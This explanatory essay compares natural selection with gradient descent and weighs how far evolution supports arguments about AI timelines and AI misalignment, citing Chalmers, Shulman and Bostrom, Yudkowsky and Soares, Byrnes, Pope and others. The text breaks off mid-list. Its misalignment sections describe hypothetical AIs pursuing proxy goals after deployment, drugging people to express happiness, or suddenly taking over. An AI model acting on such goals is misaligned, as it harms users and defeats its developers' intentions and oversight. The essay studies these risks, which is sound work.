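# Natural selection and gradient descent: how they differ, and what the differences do to arguments about AI timelines and misalignment

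## Two arguments that start from evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence, and engineers use gradient descent to train nearly all current AI models. Since the 1970s, writers on AI have drawn two different lessons about AI from evolution. Some argue that people will probably build human-level AI before long, since evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight (the timelines argument). Others argue that a powerful AI system will probably not pursue what its makers trained it for, since humans do not pursue what evolution selected for (the misalignment argument). An AI is usually called "misaligned" if its goals differ from those its makers intended.

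### The two processes

Natural selection is the change in a population's genes that results when carriers of some variants leave more descendants than others. Suppose 10 per cent of a population of organisms that reproduce by copying themselves carry a certain variant, and that carriers leave 1.1 surviving offspring on average while the rest leave 1.0. In the next generation, the carriers' share is (0.10 × 1.1) / (0.10 × 1.1 + 0.90 × 1.0), or about 10.9 per cent. If the advantage holds, the variant reaches half the population after about 23 generations. New variants come from mutations, which are copying errors that arise whether or not they would help. The rate of spread doesn't depend on why carriers do better, so a variant for sharper eyesight and a variant for better digestion spread equally fast if they add the same number of offspring.

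Gradient descent trains a model by computing how its error changes with each parameter and moving every parameter a small step that lowers the error. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For example, a toy model with two parameters, w and b, might predict y = wx + b. If w starts at 1 and b at 0, and the model is given a training example in which x is 2 and the right answer is 5, it predicts 2, so its squared error is (2 − 5)² = 9. The slope of that error is −12 with respect to w and −6 with respect to b, so raising either parameter lowers the error, and raising w lowers it twice as fast. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small step size, say 0.01, and subtracts the result from the parameter. The new values are w = 1.12 and b = 0.06, the prediction becomes 2.30, and the error falls to 7.29. Training a large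 language model applies the same kind of step to billions of weights at once, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts the number of steps in the billions.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, and its error is larger the less probability it gave to the word that came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples the developers picked, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt and receives a score instead of a right answer to copy, and the gradient step makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The score can come from a test, such as whether a program ran, or from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

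### The timelines argument

An early version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, did not number his premises, but they are easy to pick out:

1. Intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses and their relatives acquired large brains independently of vertebrates, and birds acquired mammal-like mental abilities in parts of the brain that mammals lack.
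2. If evolution managed to build something, then designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.
3. Human culture searches much as evolution does, by trying many possibilities and combining the successes, but orders of magnitude faster.
4. So people can build intelligence in about the time that other large technical achievements have taken.

Moravec wrote that the evolved examples of intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same". He drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He also thought that human equivalence might come within about a decade. That forecast failed, but it rested on his estimate of how quickly computers could match the brain's speed, not on the evolutionary premises, which contain no date.

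The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a tighter form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical means and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce AI of at least human level before long.
3. So there will be such AI before long, unless something stops people from using their ability to build it (a disaster, say, or a decision not to).

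Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so designers who have both should be much faster. By "before long" he means within centuries. His own credence in human-level AI before 2100 was somewhere over one half, and in 2010 he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. He notes that an opponent might object that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

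Neither version settles how engineers are supposed to do it, and this matters a good deal for any comparison with gradient descent. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore split the argument in two. Their argument from problem difficulty leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes, meaning roughly that most planets with life would get there.
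3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Their argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but replaces the third with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all of the relevant natural selection using genetic algorithms, which are programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions. If so, engineers can get intelligence the way evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom doubt this version because they estimate that even a century of steady hardware improvement would not provide enough computation unless more efficient search methods greatly reduced the amount needed.

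The third premise of the argument from problem difficulty, that a task blind search can do is within reach of engineers, is weaker than it looks. It requires engineers to be at least roughly as good as evolution at finding designs for intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this must come from outside the evolutionary argument. But if engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, the appeal to evolution would be unnecessary. In 2012 the premise assumed that engineers would be ingenious enough, without specifying how. Now that gradient descent is the working method, the premise can be examined piece by piece.

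The second premise has its own problem, which is an observation selection effect. Any evolved observer will find that intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces it. The inhabitants of that planet will still find that evolution produced their ancestors, just as they would in a universe where most life-bearing planets produce intelligence. So the fact that humans evolved does not, on its face, show which case is ours.

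How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which there are many observers. Hard evolution yields very few, so the assumption nearly rules it out, even when other evidence strongly favours it. Some people will find that too strong a conclusion to reach by reflection alone. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all observers of some relevant class. Your existence then does not support easy evolution, and you have to look for evidence in facts that the selection effect did not guarantee.

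Shulman and Bostrom find two sorts of evidence, one of which is intelligence outside the observer's own ancestry. Any evolved observer must find intelligence in its own ancestry, but it could exist without clever octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and complex learning and tool use arose on both sides of the split. Moravec's octopuses are therefore better evidence than they may have seemed in 1976. They don't cover the whole path to human-level intelligence, because both lineages inherited a nervous system from that ancestor and no surviving lineage except ours has reached that level.

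The other clue is the timing of evolution. If intelligence required a long series of improbable steps, most of the rare planets where it evolved would reach it near the end of their habitable period. Earth seems to have reached it with about a billion years to spare. In one model that Shulman and Bostrom cite, if seven such steps were needed, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Models of this kind also make it unlikely that more than one such step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not defeat the timelines argument, though on the Self-Sampling Assumption the remaining support is mixed and perhaps moderate.

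### The misalignment argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the field, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", contains a story about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book's arguments on the forum LessWrong, retells it. One alien notes that evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in spreading its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. It expects humans to care about that and nothing else. The other alien expects an assortment of drives that happened to go along with fitness, and expects humans to keep following those drives even after they learn what fitness is. The second alien is right. Set out as premises, the chapter's reasoning is roughly this:

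1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors according to one outward result, how well they spread their genes.
2. It left humans with desires for things that accompanied this result in the ancestral environment, such as sweet food and sex. It did not leave them with a desire for the result itself.
3. When people gained enough control over their surroundings, they found ways to satisfy those desires that do nothing for the result.
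4. Gradient descent, too, shapes a system's inner workings only by way of outward results.
5. An AI much more capable than any human will have options that never came up in its training.
6. So its desires will probably be for things that merely accompanied good results in training, and it will satisfy them in ways that its makers did not want and could not foresee.

Among our ancestors' foods, sweetness and energy came together. An ancestor who liked sweet things and an ancestor who wanted calories would have eaten the same fruit and left the same number of children, so selection could not favor the second over the first. Then chemists made sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories, and people bought it. Contraception separates sex from offspring in the same way. An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Thou Art Godshatter*, imagines creatures who, unlike humans, care only about genetic fitness.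 They would have sex only to reproduce, and they would refuse sweets as soon as sweets became bad for survival.

The book's counterpart in AI is Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to delight its users and keep them paying. Mink behaves as they hope during training, but the preference behind that behaviour might be best satisfied by strings of gibberish that no user ever typed. Training could not have corrected this, because the gibberish never appeared in it. AI Frontiers gives a cruder example, in which a system trained on human approval finds it can do best by drugging people into expressing happiness. *IABIED Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

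### The premise in common

Both arguments start from a fact about evolution and need a premise to apply it to AI. The premise for timelines is that a task that was not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. The premise for misalignment is that gradient descent shapes a system's inner workings in the way that natural selection shaped ours. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares describe both processes as "optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". A reader who decides that evolution is uninformative about AI development has to give up both premises, and should become less sure of both conclusions to the extent that they believed them because of evolution. It would be inconsistent to dismiss evolution as evidence about what AI will want but rely on it as evidence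 about how soon AI will arrive, unless one can name a difference between evolution and AI development that matters for goals but not for ability.

A difference between natural selection and gradient descent may well affect the two arguments differently, because they depend on different similarities. The timelines argument requires only that engineers' methods be no worse than selection at finding intelligence, so its conclusion gets stronger if gradient descent is far better. The misalignment argument requires that, in both processes, good outward results leave the system's goals undetermined. If gradient descent extracts much more information from each training example than selection did from each generation, that supports short timelines. It also weakens the misalignment argument, but only if some of the extra information bears on the system's goals.

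### Undercutting and refuting

A thermometer reads 39 °C, and a mother concludes that her child has a fever. Then she notices that the thermometer had been lying on a radiator. Her discovery undercuts the conclusion because the reading is now weaker evidence of a fever, but it doesn't show that the child is well. A reading of 36.8 °C from a working thermometer would refute the conclusion.

How far evidence shifts belief in a hypothesis depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives even odds, on other grounds, to the hypothesis that training tends to miss its target, and thinks the human case is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Their belief in the hypothesis rises to 80 per cent. If a critic then shows that the human case has no bearing on AI, which makes it equally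 probable either way, their belief returns to 50 per cent. To lower it further, the critic needs evidence of another kind, for example from experiments on trained models.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the observation selection effect is an undercutter of this kind. Evolved observers are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether evolving it is easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio is one. The finding is therefore no reason to expect AI soon, though this doesn't show that AI is far away. The conclusions of both evolutionary arguments also have support that doesn't depend on evolution. Chalmers argues for human-level AI from the possibility of simulating a brain, and *IABIED Book Review* lists two other grounds for Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism: human values are a tiny target among all possible goals, and engineers may get only one attempt at a superhuman system.

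### One case and the usual case

Human beings are a single case, which is enough to show that something can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Birds, for example, show that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but they are not a good guide to how many years a workshop will need to build an aeroplane.

The existence proof supports part of the timelines argument by showing that ordinary matter can produce human-level intelligence, which is true however selection and gradient descent differ. The conclusion that AI will reach that level "before long" also depends on two claims about what we should expect: that evolution's success was not a fluke, and that engineers search at least about as well as evolution did.

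One case is also enough to support a modest form of the misalignment argument. Human evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that wants other things, so we can't assume that a trained system wants what its training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that misalignment is almost certain, but one species on one planet can't establish how often it happens. The human case can support their expectation only with an explanation of why it turned out as it did. Their explanation is that seeking sweetness and seeking calories led to the same behaviour while human desires were evolving, so selection didn't favour one over the other. How far this applies to AI depends on whether gradient descent, and the people who choose the training data, also fail to separate goals that lead to the same behaviour.

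## What evolution is compared with, and whether it had an objective

Anyone who compares gradient descent with natural selection has to decide which part of AI development natural selection resembles. Selection changed the human genome over many thousands of generations, and the genome builds a brain that learns within a single lifetime. The slow process that shapes the learner is the outer loop, and the learner's own faster learning is the inner loop.

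AI development also has two levels. Researchers write and revise training code over years, and each time they run it, gradient descent adjusts a model's weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution to a training run, with gradient descent as the counterpart of the outer loop. Two critics of that comparison, Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, treat gradient descent as the counterpart of the inner loop. They compare evolution to the researchers, who choose a model's architecture (the layout of its parts) and its reward function (the rule for scoring its attempts).

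| In human evolution | If evolution is like a training run | If evolution is like the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | People choosing the architecture, learning rule and reward function |
| The genome | The model's weights | The training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the finished model learns while in use | Gradient descent |
| An adult human | The trained model | The trained model |

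### Evolution as a training run

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, compares evolution to a training run. The paper is about training that produces a system which does its own searching, as a chess program does when it considers many moves and picks the one that rates best by some internal standard. Gradient descent might produce a model that searches by its own standard, which could differ from the one used to score the model in training. Evolution is the precedent, because selection scored brains by genetic fitness and produced brains that make plans in pursuit of other things.

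In this comparison, the ancestral environment corresponds to training, and the modern world corresponds to deployment, the use of a model after training. Humans then look like a model that did well throughout training and went astray after deployment. People kept their old drives after they learned what fitness is, so ignorance doesn't explain the change. Soares makes this point in a passage that opens *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate on LessWrong.

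### Evolution as the researcher

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks this puts selection in the wrong place. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), published in 2021, he uses the example of an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code for training and running the player, childhood to the training, and an adult to the trained player. Selection has no counterpart in this example because engineers wrote the code.

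Byrnes argues against the forecast that human-level AI will arise in the way the human brain did. The forecast requires an automated search that finds the AI's algorithm. The search must also do the important design work, so that the programmers can't say how the resulting algorithm learns. Finally, the algorithm must be able to think without the search still running, as people can think without further evolution. Byrnes can imagine any two of these conditions holding, but he doesn't expect all three.

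Byrnes draws part of his case from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't run generations of automated search over possible flying machines. He wrote in 2021 that people had likewise directly invented every learning algorithm his readers would have heard of. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, combined many learning techniques, and people wrote every one of them, except perhaps for the values of some adjustable settings.

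His explanation is that automated design works best for things that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier is a good example, since a computer can run it thousands of times a second, and nobody could write down all the information about the shapes and colours of trucks that it requires. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks in a single trial, but it works by a few simple principles, such as that patterns seen before are likely to recur.

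Developers who wanted to copy evolution faithfully would be limited by how long each trial takes. Their search would have to start a learner from nothing, let it build up an understanding of the world, score it, alter it slightly and start again. Byrnes guesses that each round would take at least weeks or months. Over any period that developers would tolerate, the search would receive perhaps dozens of bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). That is enough to tune some settings, but probably not enough to invent a learning algorithm that no programmer would have thought of. Programmers who had waited months for a result would also want to look at it and fix what was wrong, which would be ordinary engineering. An algorithm that nobody understood would also run slowly. For example, a search limited to multiplying matrices might find a way to sort a list, but ordinary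 sorting code would be far faster.

The obvious objection is that automated search may yet find a learning algorithm. In the LessWrong discussion *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked whether gradient descent is better compared to the brain's own learning rule. Charlie Steiner broadly agreed, but replied that future systems might do a lot of learning about how to learn, in which case evolution could be the better comparison. Byrnes's appeal to history doesn't rule this out, because a single success would break the pattern. His argument from cost is better, but it assumes that each trial has to run until the learner has a rich understanding of the world. A search could instead test small learners on short tasks and enlarge the ones that do well.

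Byrnes says the weakest link in his argument is the possibility that a model could leave training with extensive knowledge and also keep extending it indefinitely on its own. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had such knowledge. Language models can also learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and gradient descent produced this ability without anyone programming it. Byrnes doubted that it would grow into open-ended learning, for two reasons. Every training task is easier for a model that already understands the subject, so it is hard to reward learning without also rewarding prior knowledge. Developers would also have to solve the problem of learning twice, once in their own code and once inside the model, when they could keep running their own algorithm while people used the system.

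In the comments on his later review, *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), Byrnes still held that publicly available models could build on new ideas only within the limited text they can take in at once, or when developers trained them further. If a model learns to extend its knowledge without these limits, gradient descent will have acted as an outer loop, and Byrnes accepts that the comparison with evolution might then be sound.

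The disagreement about machines also rests on one about how much people learn within their lifetimes. Byrnes thinks that selection mostly produced a learning process and its rewards. Another school, which he associates with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives lifetime learning a smaller part, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. If selection encoded much of an adult's motivation directly in the genome, then an adult human looks something like the product of one long training run. If selection produced only rewards and a way of learning from them, the researcher comparison is better. Few people would deny that a taste for ice cream involves both an innate response to sugar and some experience of ice cream, so the dispute is partly about degree.

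### One training run or two

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope uses the researcher comparison against the misalignment argument. He argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, in which nearly the same code started afresh on different data, rather than one model that evolution trained in one place and deployed in another. A child on the savannah ate fruit and meat, found them rewarding, and came to like them, and a child in Chicago comes to like ice cream in the same way. Their tastes differ because they grew up on different diets, and this difference is not evidence about whether a single learner will keep its tastes when its surroundings change.

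Elsewhere Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He doesn't claim this is easy, since developers often use trained models as reward functions, and nobody knows exactly which actions those models reward.

Pope's point removes most of the supposed examples of a trained mind changing its behaviour after deployment, but not all, because some people were already adults when the new options appeared. A woman who was thirty when the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960 had formed her desires without it. If she then took it, she was a single learner acting on old desires in a new way, and she had fewer children as a result. The third premise of the misalignment argument describes nothing more than this, and it holds however many training runs we count.

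Things can also go wrong in two ways if evolution is compared with a researcher. A designer who wants one outcome may reward another that usually accompanies it, and a learner may come to value something other than its reward. Sucralose is an example of the first problem, because it succeeds by providing the sweetness our brains reward rather than nourishment. Engineers could make the same kind of mistake if they choose a reward because it tracks what they want in tests.

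Pope has his own good example of the gap between rewards and values. He imagines a button that would stimulate your reward circuits as strongly as possible but would also kill someone you love. Most people wouldn't press it; although they learned from reward, it isn't what they want. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes makes the general point that a model trained on a reward need not aim to maximise that reward, or even know what it is. He thinks evolution illustrates this perfectly well, although other examples would do.

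So Pope's argument mostly shifts the problem rather than solving it, but the shifted problem looks milder, because a person's values usually have a lot to do with what that person has found rewarding. Someone who grew up with dogs and loved them would probably not use great power to bring about a world without dogs. The refusal to press the button is also somewhat reassuring, since the person doesn't pursue reward but stays loyal to someone who made life rewarding. If AI systems learned values like this, developers who rewarded honesty might get something recognisably like honesty.

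Byrnes is less comfortable. He imagines a designer called Ev who built the first modern humans on the savannah, gave them a learning algorithm and a set of sensible drives, checked that they had plenty of offspring, and left them alone for 100,000 years. When she returned, she would find people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, planning their lives around the position of Jupiter, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* answered that a lot had survived, since people still work hard to avoid pain and injury, even from new dangers such as car accidents. Both are right about human history, but it is hard to say which parts an AI would repeat.

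This evidence has an advantage over evolution because billions of people have learned values from rewards, whereas our species evolved once. These people share almost the same reward circuits, so they are not independent cases, but they do show which outcomes are common among learners of one kind. Pope once weighed the evidence about how a trained system's values relate to its training, giving about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning, about 4 per cent to evolution, and the rest to other sources such as economics and machine learning. He later gave considerably more weight to results from machine learning.

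In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* he goes further and concludes that human evolution provides no evidence of AI misalignment, because we understand what went wrong and AI developers don't do it. One reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since they nearly always differ in mechanism from the present one. That seems right, within limits. If two processes share part of a mechanism, such as rewarding a stand-in for the intended result, a failure of that part in one process is still some evidence about the other.

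Better evidence can make the comparison with evolution worth very little, though. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) compares using evolution to estimating casualties in the Ukraine war from the average of all past wars, when figures from that war exist, even if they are poor. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly fault Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and analogies. Whether tests on trained models are good enough to replace that comparison depends on what they test. We can learn more from them about today's models than about systems that keep learning for years and have options no model has had yet.

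### Whether selection had a target

The writer Kaj Sotala disputes the argument's assumption that evolution "trained" humans for genetic fitness. In his view, selection acts on traits, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours them.

Peppered moths show what he means. Suppose that each moth has 300 offspring and that, in a sooty city, 1 per cent of light moths' offspring survive to breed, which gives light moths a fitness of 3. Birds find dark moths harder to see, so 1.33 per cent of their offspring survive, which gives dark moths a fitness of 4. If the two kinds start out equally common, dark moths make up almost 90 per cent of the population after seven generations. Sotala would say that selection favoured darkness, and that the fitness figures of 4 and 3 show by how much. When the factories cleaned up, selection favoured lightness instead and reversed the change. "Maximise fitness"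 describes both periods, but it hides this reversal.

Selection can favour some traits and later disfavour them without any change in the physical environment. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill off their rivals. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that have stopped making it do better. The antidote then becomes unnecessary, so strains without it do better still, and the population is again vulnerable to a strain that makes both.

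Selection can even lower the average fitness of a population. The first few bushes to evolve trunks prosper by overshadowing their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and have less energy left for fruit. Sotala concludes that there was never one thing that humans were supposed to want. He would expect an AI trained on a single unchanging criterion to be more faithful to that criterion than humans are to fitness.

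A commenter replied that reinforcement learning has shifting targets too. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, improved partly by playing against versions of itself. Early in such training, a crude trick may win games and earn reward, but it loses later, when every version knows how to answer it. Sotala answered that the reward in Go is always for winning, and that the bacteria are more like a program rewarded first for winning and then for losing.

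The commenter has the stronger argument here. The bacteria compete in something like rock-paper-scissors. When a program learns that game by playing copies of itself, rock wins more often for a while and then stops doing so, although the rules never change. Average scores needn't rise either, since two equally good players still win equally often. In evolution, the constant rule is that variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common. Dark moths and, later, light moths each spread because more of them survived, not because a colour was picked at random.

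That gives selection a criterion but not a purpose. TechneMarke, one of the two debaters in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, began by arguing that humans are misaligned with evolution but came to think that the statement barely makes sense, because evolution doesn't plan ahead and has nothing like a goal for humans to betray. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the same objection, but accepts that the argument can be restated by treating evolution as a loss function, the formula for a model's error that gradient descent reduces. The restated argument is that strong selection for X can produce a creature that tries to get Y, which doesn't require evolution to have a purpose. The lack of purpose still matters when people call the invention of condoms a failure, because no one had wanted a different outcome, as the makers of a misaligned AI would.

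Sotala also accepts that a drive can persist after it stops having the effect that made selection favour it. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has diverged so completely from its evolutionary origins that we should expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable.

### Whether eight billion people are a failure

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a great success if we judge them by the number of descendants they leave. By his count, humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence often broke the link between a species' drives and its reproduction, we should find traces of clever species that died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of elephants.

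The missing ruins don't show much, because as far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has ever built cities. That single case is also subject to an observation selection effect like the one that weakens the timelines argument, since only a species that has survived can consider the question.

The population figure is harder to dismiss, and Cannell defends it against TechneMarke in their debate. TechneMarke compares people with what they could do, rather than with apes. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children avoid having them. Even Elon Musk, whom Cannell offers as an example of high genetic fitness, could have far more offspring through sperm donation if that were his aim. Cannell replies that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so we should judge the species as a whole. He also argues that a brain running on 20 watts can't calculate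 the effect of every choice on its genes, and that a set of drives is the best design such a brain could have.

TechneMarke replies to the argument from human population size that technology helps with almost any goal. Humans built it for their own reasons, and it made them powerful, which for now has led to more copies of their DNA. To find out what people want, TechneMarke argues, we should look at what they do once they no longer have to worry about survival.

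Selection changes the shares of competing variants, which population growth doesn't measure. If a population grows from one million to eight billion and 10 per cent of it carries some variant both before and after, selection hasn't favoured that variant at all. The growth mostly reflects people's greater ability to control their surroundings. A species that cared only about fitness would have multiplied as it learned to farm and cure disease, but so would one with various drives that still usually led to children. The growth is therefore weak evidence about which kind of species humans are. It does count against the extreme view that a species' drives stop leading to reproduction altogether as soon as it becomes clever.

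Contraception is weaker evidence of a sudden break than it first appears because, as Sotala points out, people limited their families long before the pill, often by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers want fewer children than farmers do, because small children are a burden to foragers, while farmers can put children to work. On this account, humans have long wanted children as well as sex, and have always weighed both desires against other things. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. The commenter who raised AlphaGo granted most of this, but replied that the same drives now result in fewer and fewer children, and birth rates in many countries are below the level that keeps a population stable.

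Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may want to pass on some of their traits, but say that people don't care about genes as such. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that selection doesn't favour DNA molecules as such either. Human red blood cells have no nucleus, and animals don't pack spare copies of their genome into every cell, though doing so would take few resources. Selection spreads heritable traits, and a parent who hopes that a daughter will have her grandmother's eyes cares about something quite close to that. A commenter wrote that humans do far better than chance at having babies but far worse than the optimum, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation.

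For AI, the interpretation depends a good deal on how many systems there are. Cannell's argument relies on populations, in which individuals' odd aims tend to cancel out. He concedes that the argument would fail if the first AI to pass some threshold suddenly took over the world, which he compares to one medieval person acquiring irresistible magic. He estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness, and he calls even that range a high risk of doom.

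### What follows for timelines and misalignment

If evolution is like a training run, it supports the timelines argument quite directly, because a larger run of gradient descent might succeed as evolution did, without new insight from researchers. But Shulman and Bostrom found that evolutionary algorithms would need a very large amount of computation, and gradient descent would too unless it is much more efficient.

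If evolution is like the researchers, training a human-level AI corresponds to one lifetime, not the whole history of life, which makes the final step seem to need far fewer resources. But somebody has to find the right learning algorithm first, and we can't tell from the human case how long that takes. Byrnes warns against treating evolution's slowness as a measure of the difficulty. Early humans gained nothing from sharing ideas until others were listening, or from listening until others had ideas to share, whereas AI developers start with a culture full of ideas. Pope, who wants to drop evolution from forecasts altogether, still thinks that progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. So the researcher comparison undercuts one argument for short timelines, which reasons from blind selection to gradient descent, but it leaves open Chalmers's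 argument, which reasons from a designer without foresight to designers who have it.

The misalignment argument is most alarming if evolution is like a training run. Neither the shifting targets of selection nor the size of the human population defeats that version of the argument. But the comparison fits present methods badly, because selection could change an adult's knowledge and habits only through a genome that builds a learner, while gradient descent directly changes what a model knows and does. The comparison would fit better if training began to produce models that keep learning by methods nobody wrote.

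If evolution is like the researchers, human history is mainly a precedent for a designer whose chosen rewards matched the intended result only under familiar conditions, and not much of one for a model that behaves well in training and changes after deployment. In ordinary human lives, learners also often come to value something other than their rewards. This is a reason to expect some misalignment, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, because human values usually stay recognisably related to what people found rewarding. The outcome also depends on how well the designer chooses, and natural selection could not choose anything with later conditions in mind.

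## How each process assigns credit for success

When a model answers a question correctly, some of its billions of weights made that answer more likely, some made it less likely, and many made no difference. The same is true of an animal's genes when it raises more young than its neighbours. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which weights or genes were responsible. Gradient descent and natural selection handle this problem very differently, and under simple assumptions we can quantify the difference.

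### One backward pass

Gradient descent uses the slope of the error with respect to each weight, meaning how the error changes as that weight changes. A procedure called backpropagation calculates these slopes. For example, a tiny network with two weights might multiply the input x by w₁ to get an intermediate value h, then multiply h by w₂ to get the output. Here, x is 2, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 3, and the correct output is 5.

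1. Run the network forwards and store the intermediate value. Here h = 1, the output is 3, and the squared error is (3 − 5)² = 4.
2. Find how the error changes with the output: 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
3. Multiply this by h to get the slope for w₂: −4 × 1 = −4.
4. Multiply the result of step 2 by w₂ to get the slope for h: −4 × 3 = −12.
5. Multiply that by x to get the slope for w₁: −12 × 2 = −24.

So raising w₁ should lower the error six times as fast as raising w₂. If we raise w₁ by 0.01, the error falls by 0.236, close to the 0.24 we'd expect from the slope.

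Computing the slope for w₁ reuses a number from the layer after it. The same reuse works at every layer of a deep network, so one backward pass gives a derivative for every parameter, with about twice the computation of a forward pass. Getting the same information by nudging one weight at a time would take a billion extra runs for a model with a billion weights.

A weight that doesn't affect the output gets no credit. If our network had a second intermediate value and multiplied it by 0 on the way to the output, the slope for the weight feeding it would be 0. These slopes are exact, but only for very small changes to the weights, for the examples in that batch, and for the measure of error the developers chose.

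### One lifetime, one result

A human child carries roughly 70 new mutations in addition to the variants it inherits. Suppose one of the new mutations raises the expected number of surviving offspring by 1 per cent and another lowers it by 1 per cent. The number of children that person goes on to have doesn't show whether either mutation had an effect, let alone which one helped.

Selection can separate a good mutation from a bad one in the same genome only over many carriers. Sex makes this easier because it reshuffles genes each generation, so only some of the descendants that inherit the good mutation also inherit the bad one. Whether the good mutation spreads then depends on its average effect across many different bodies. In a lineage that reproduces by copying itself, the two mutations stay together unless a further mutation removes one of them.

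Luck hides small effects on the number of surviving children. If people have two surviving children on average, and the number varies at random around that, the standard deviation is about 1.4. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage adds only 0.02 children on average. It would take about 5,000 carriers for that advantage to be as large as the typical error in their average, and a new mutation starts with one carrier. In the standard model of a large population, a new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears by chance about 98 per cent of the time. Random differences between batches of examples can also hide a small slope in gradient descent, but gradient descent doesn't depend on a chance mutation to try the change.

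A gene can also spread without benefiting the animal that carries it. Some mice carry a cluster of genes called the t haplotype, which poisons sperm that lack it. Sperm that carry the cluster swim badly, but it still spreads because it disables the sperm they compete with.

### A billion parameters and a thousand mutants

Take a model with d = 1 billion parameters, and make n = 1,000 mutants by adding a small random number to every parameter. To compare these mutants with one gradient step, we need four assumptions:

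- Over such short distances, the score changes in proportion to the distance moved in any given direction.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- The test measures each mutant's score without error.
- All the steps we compare have the same length.

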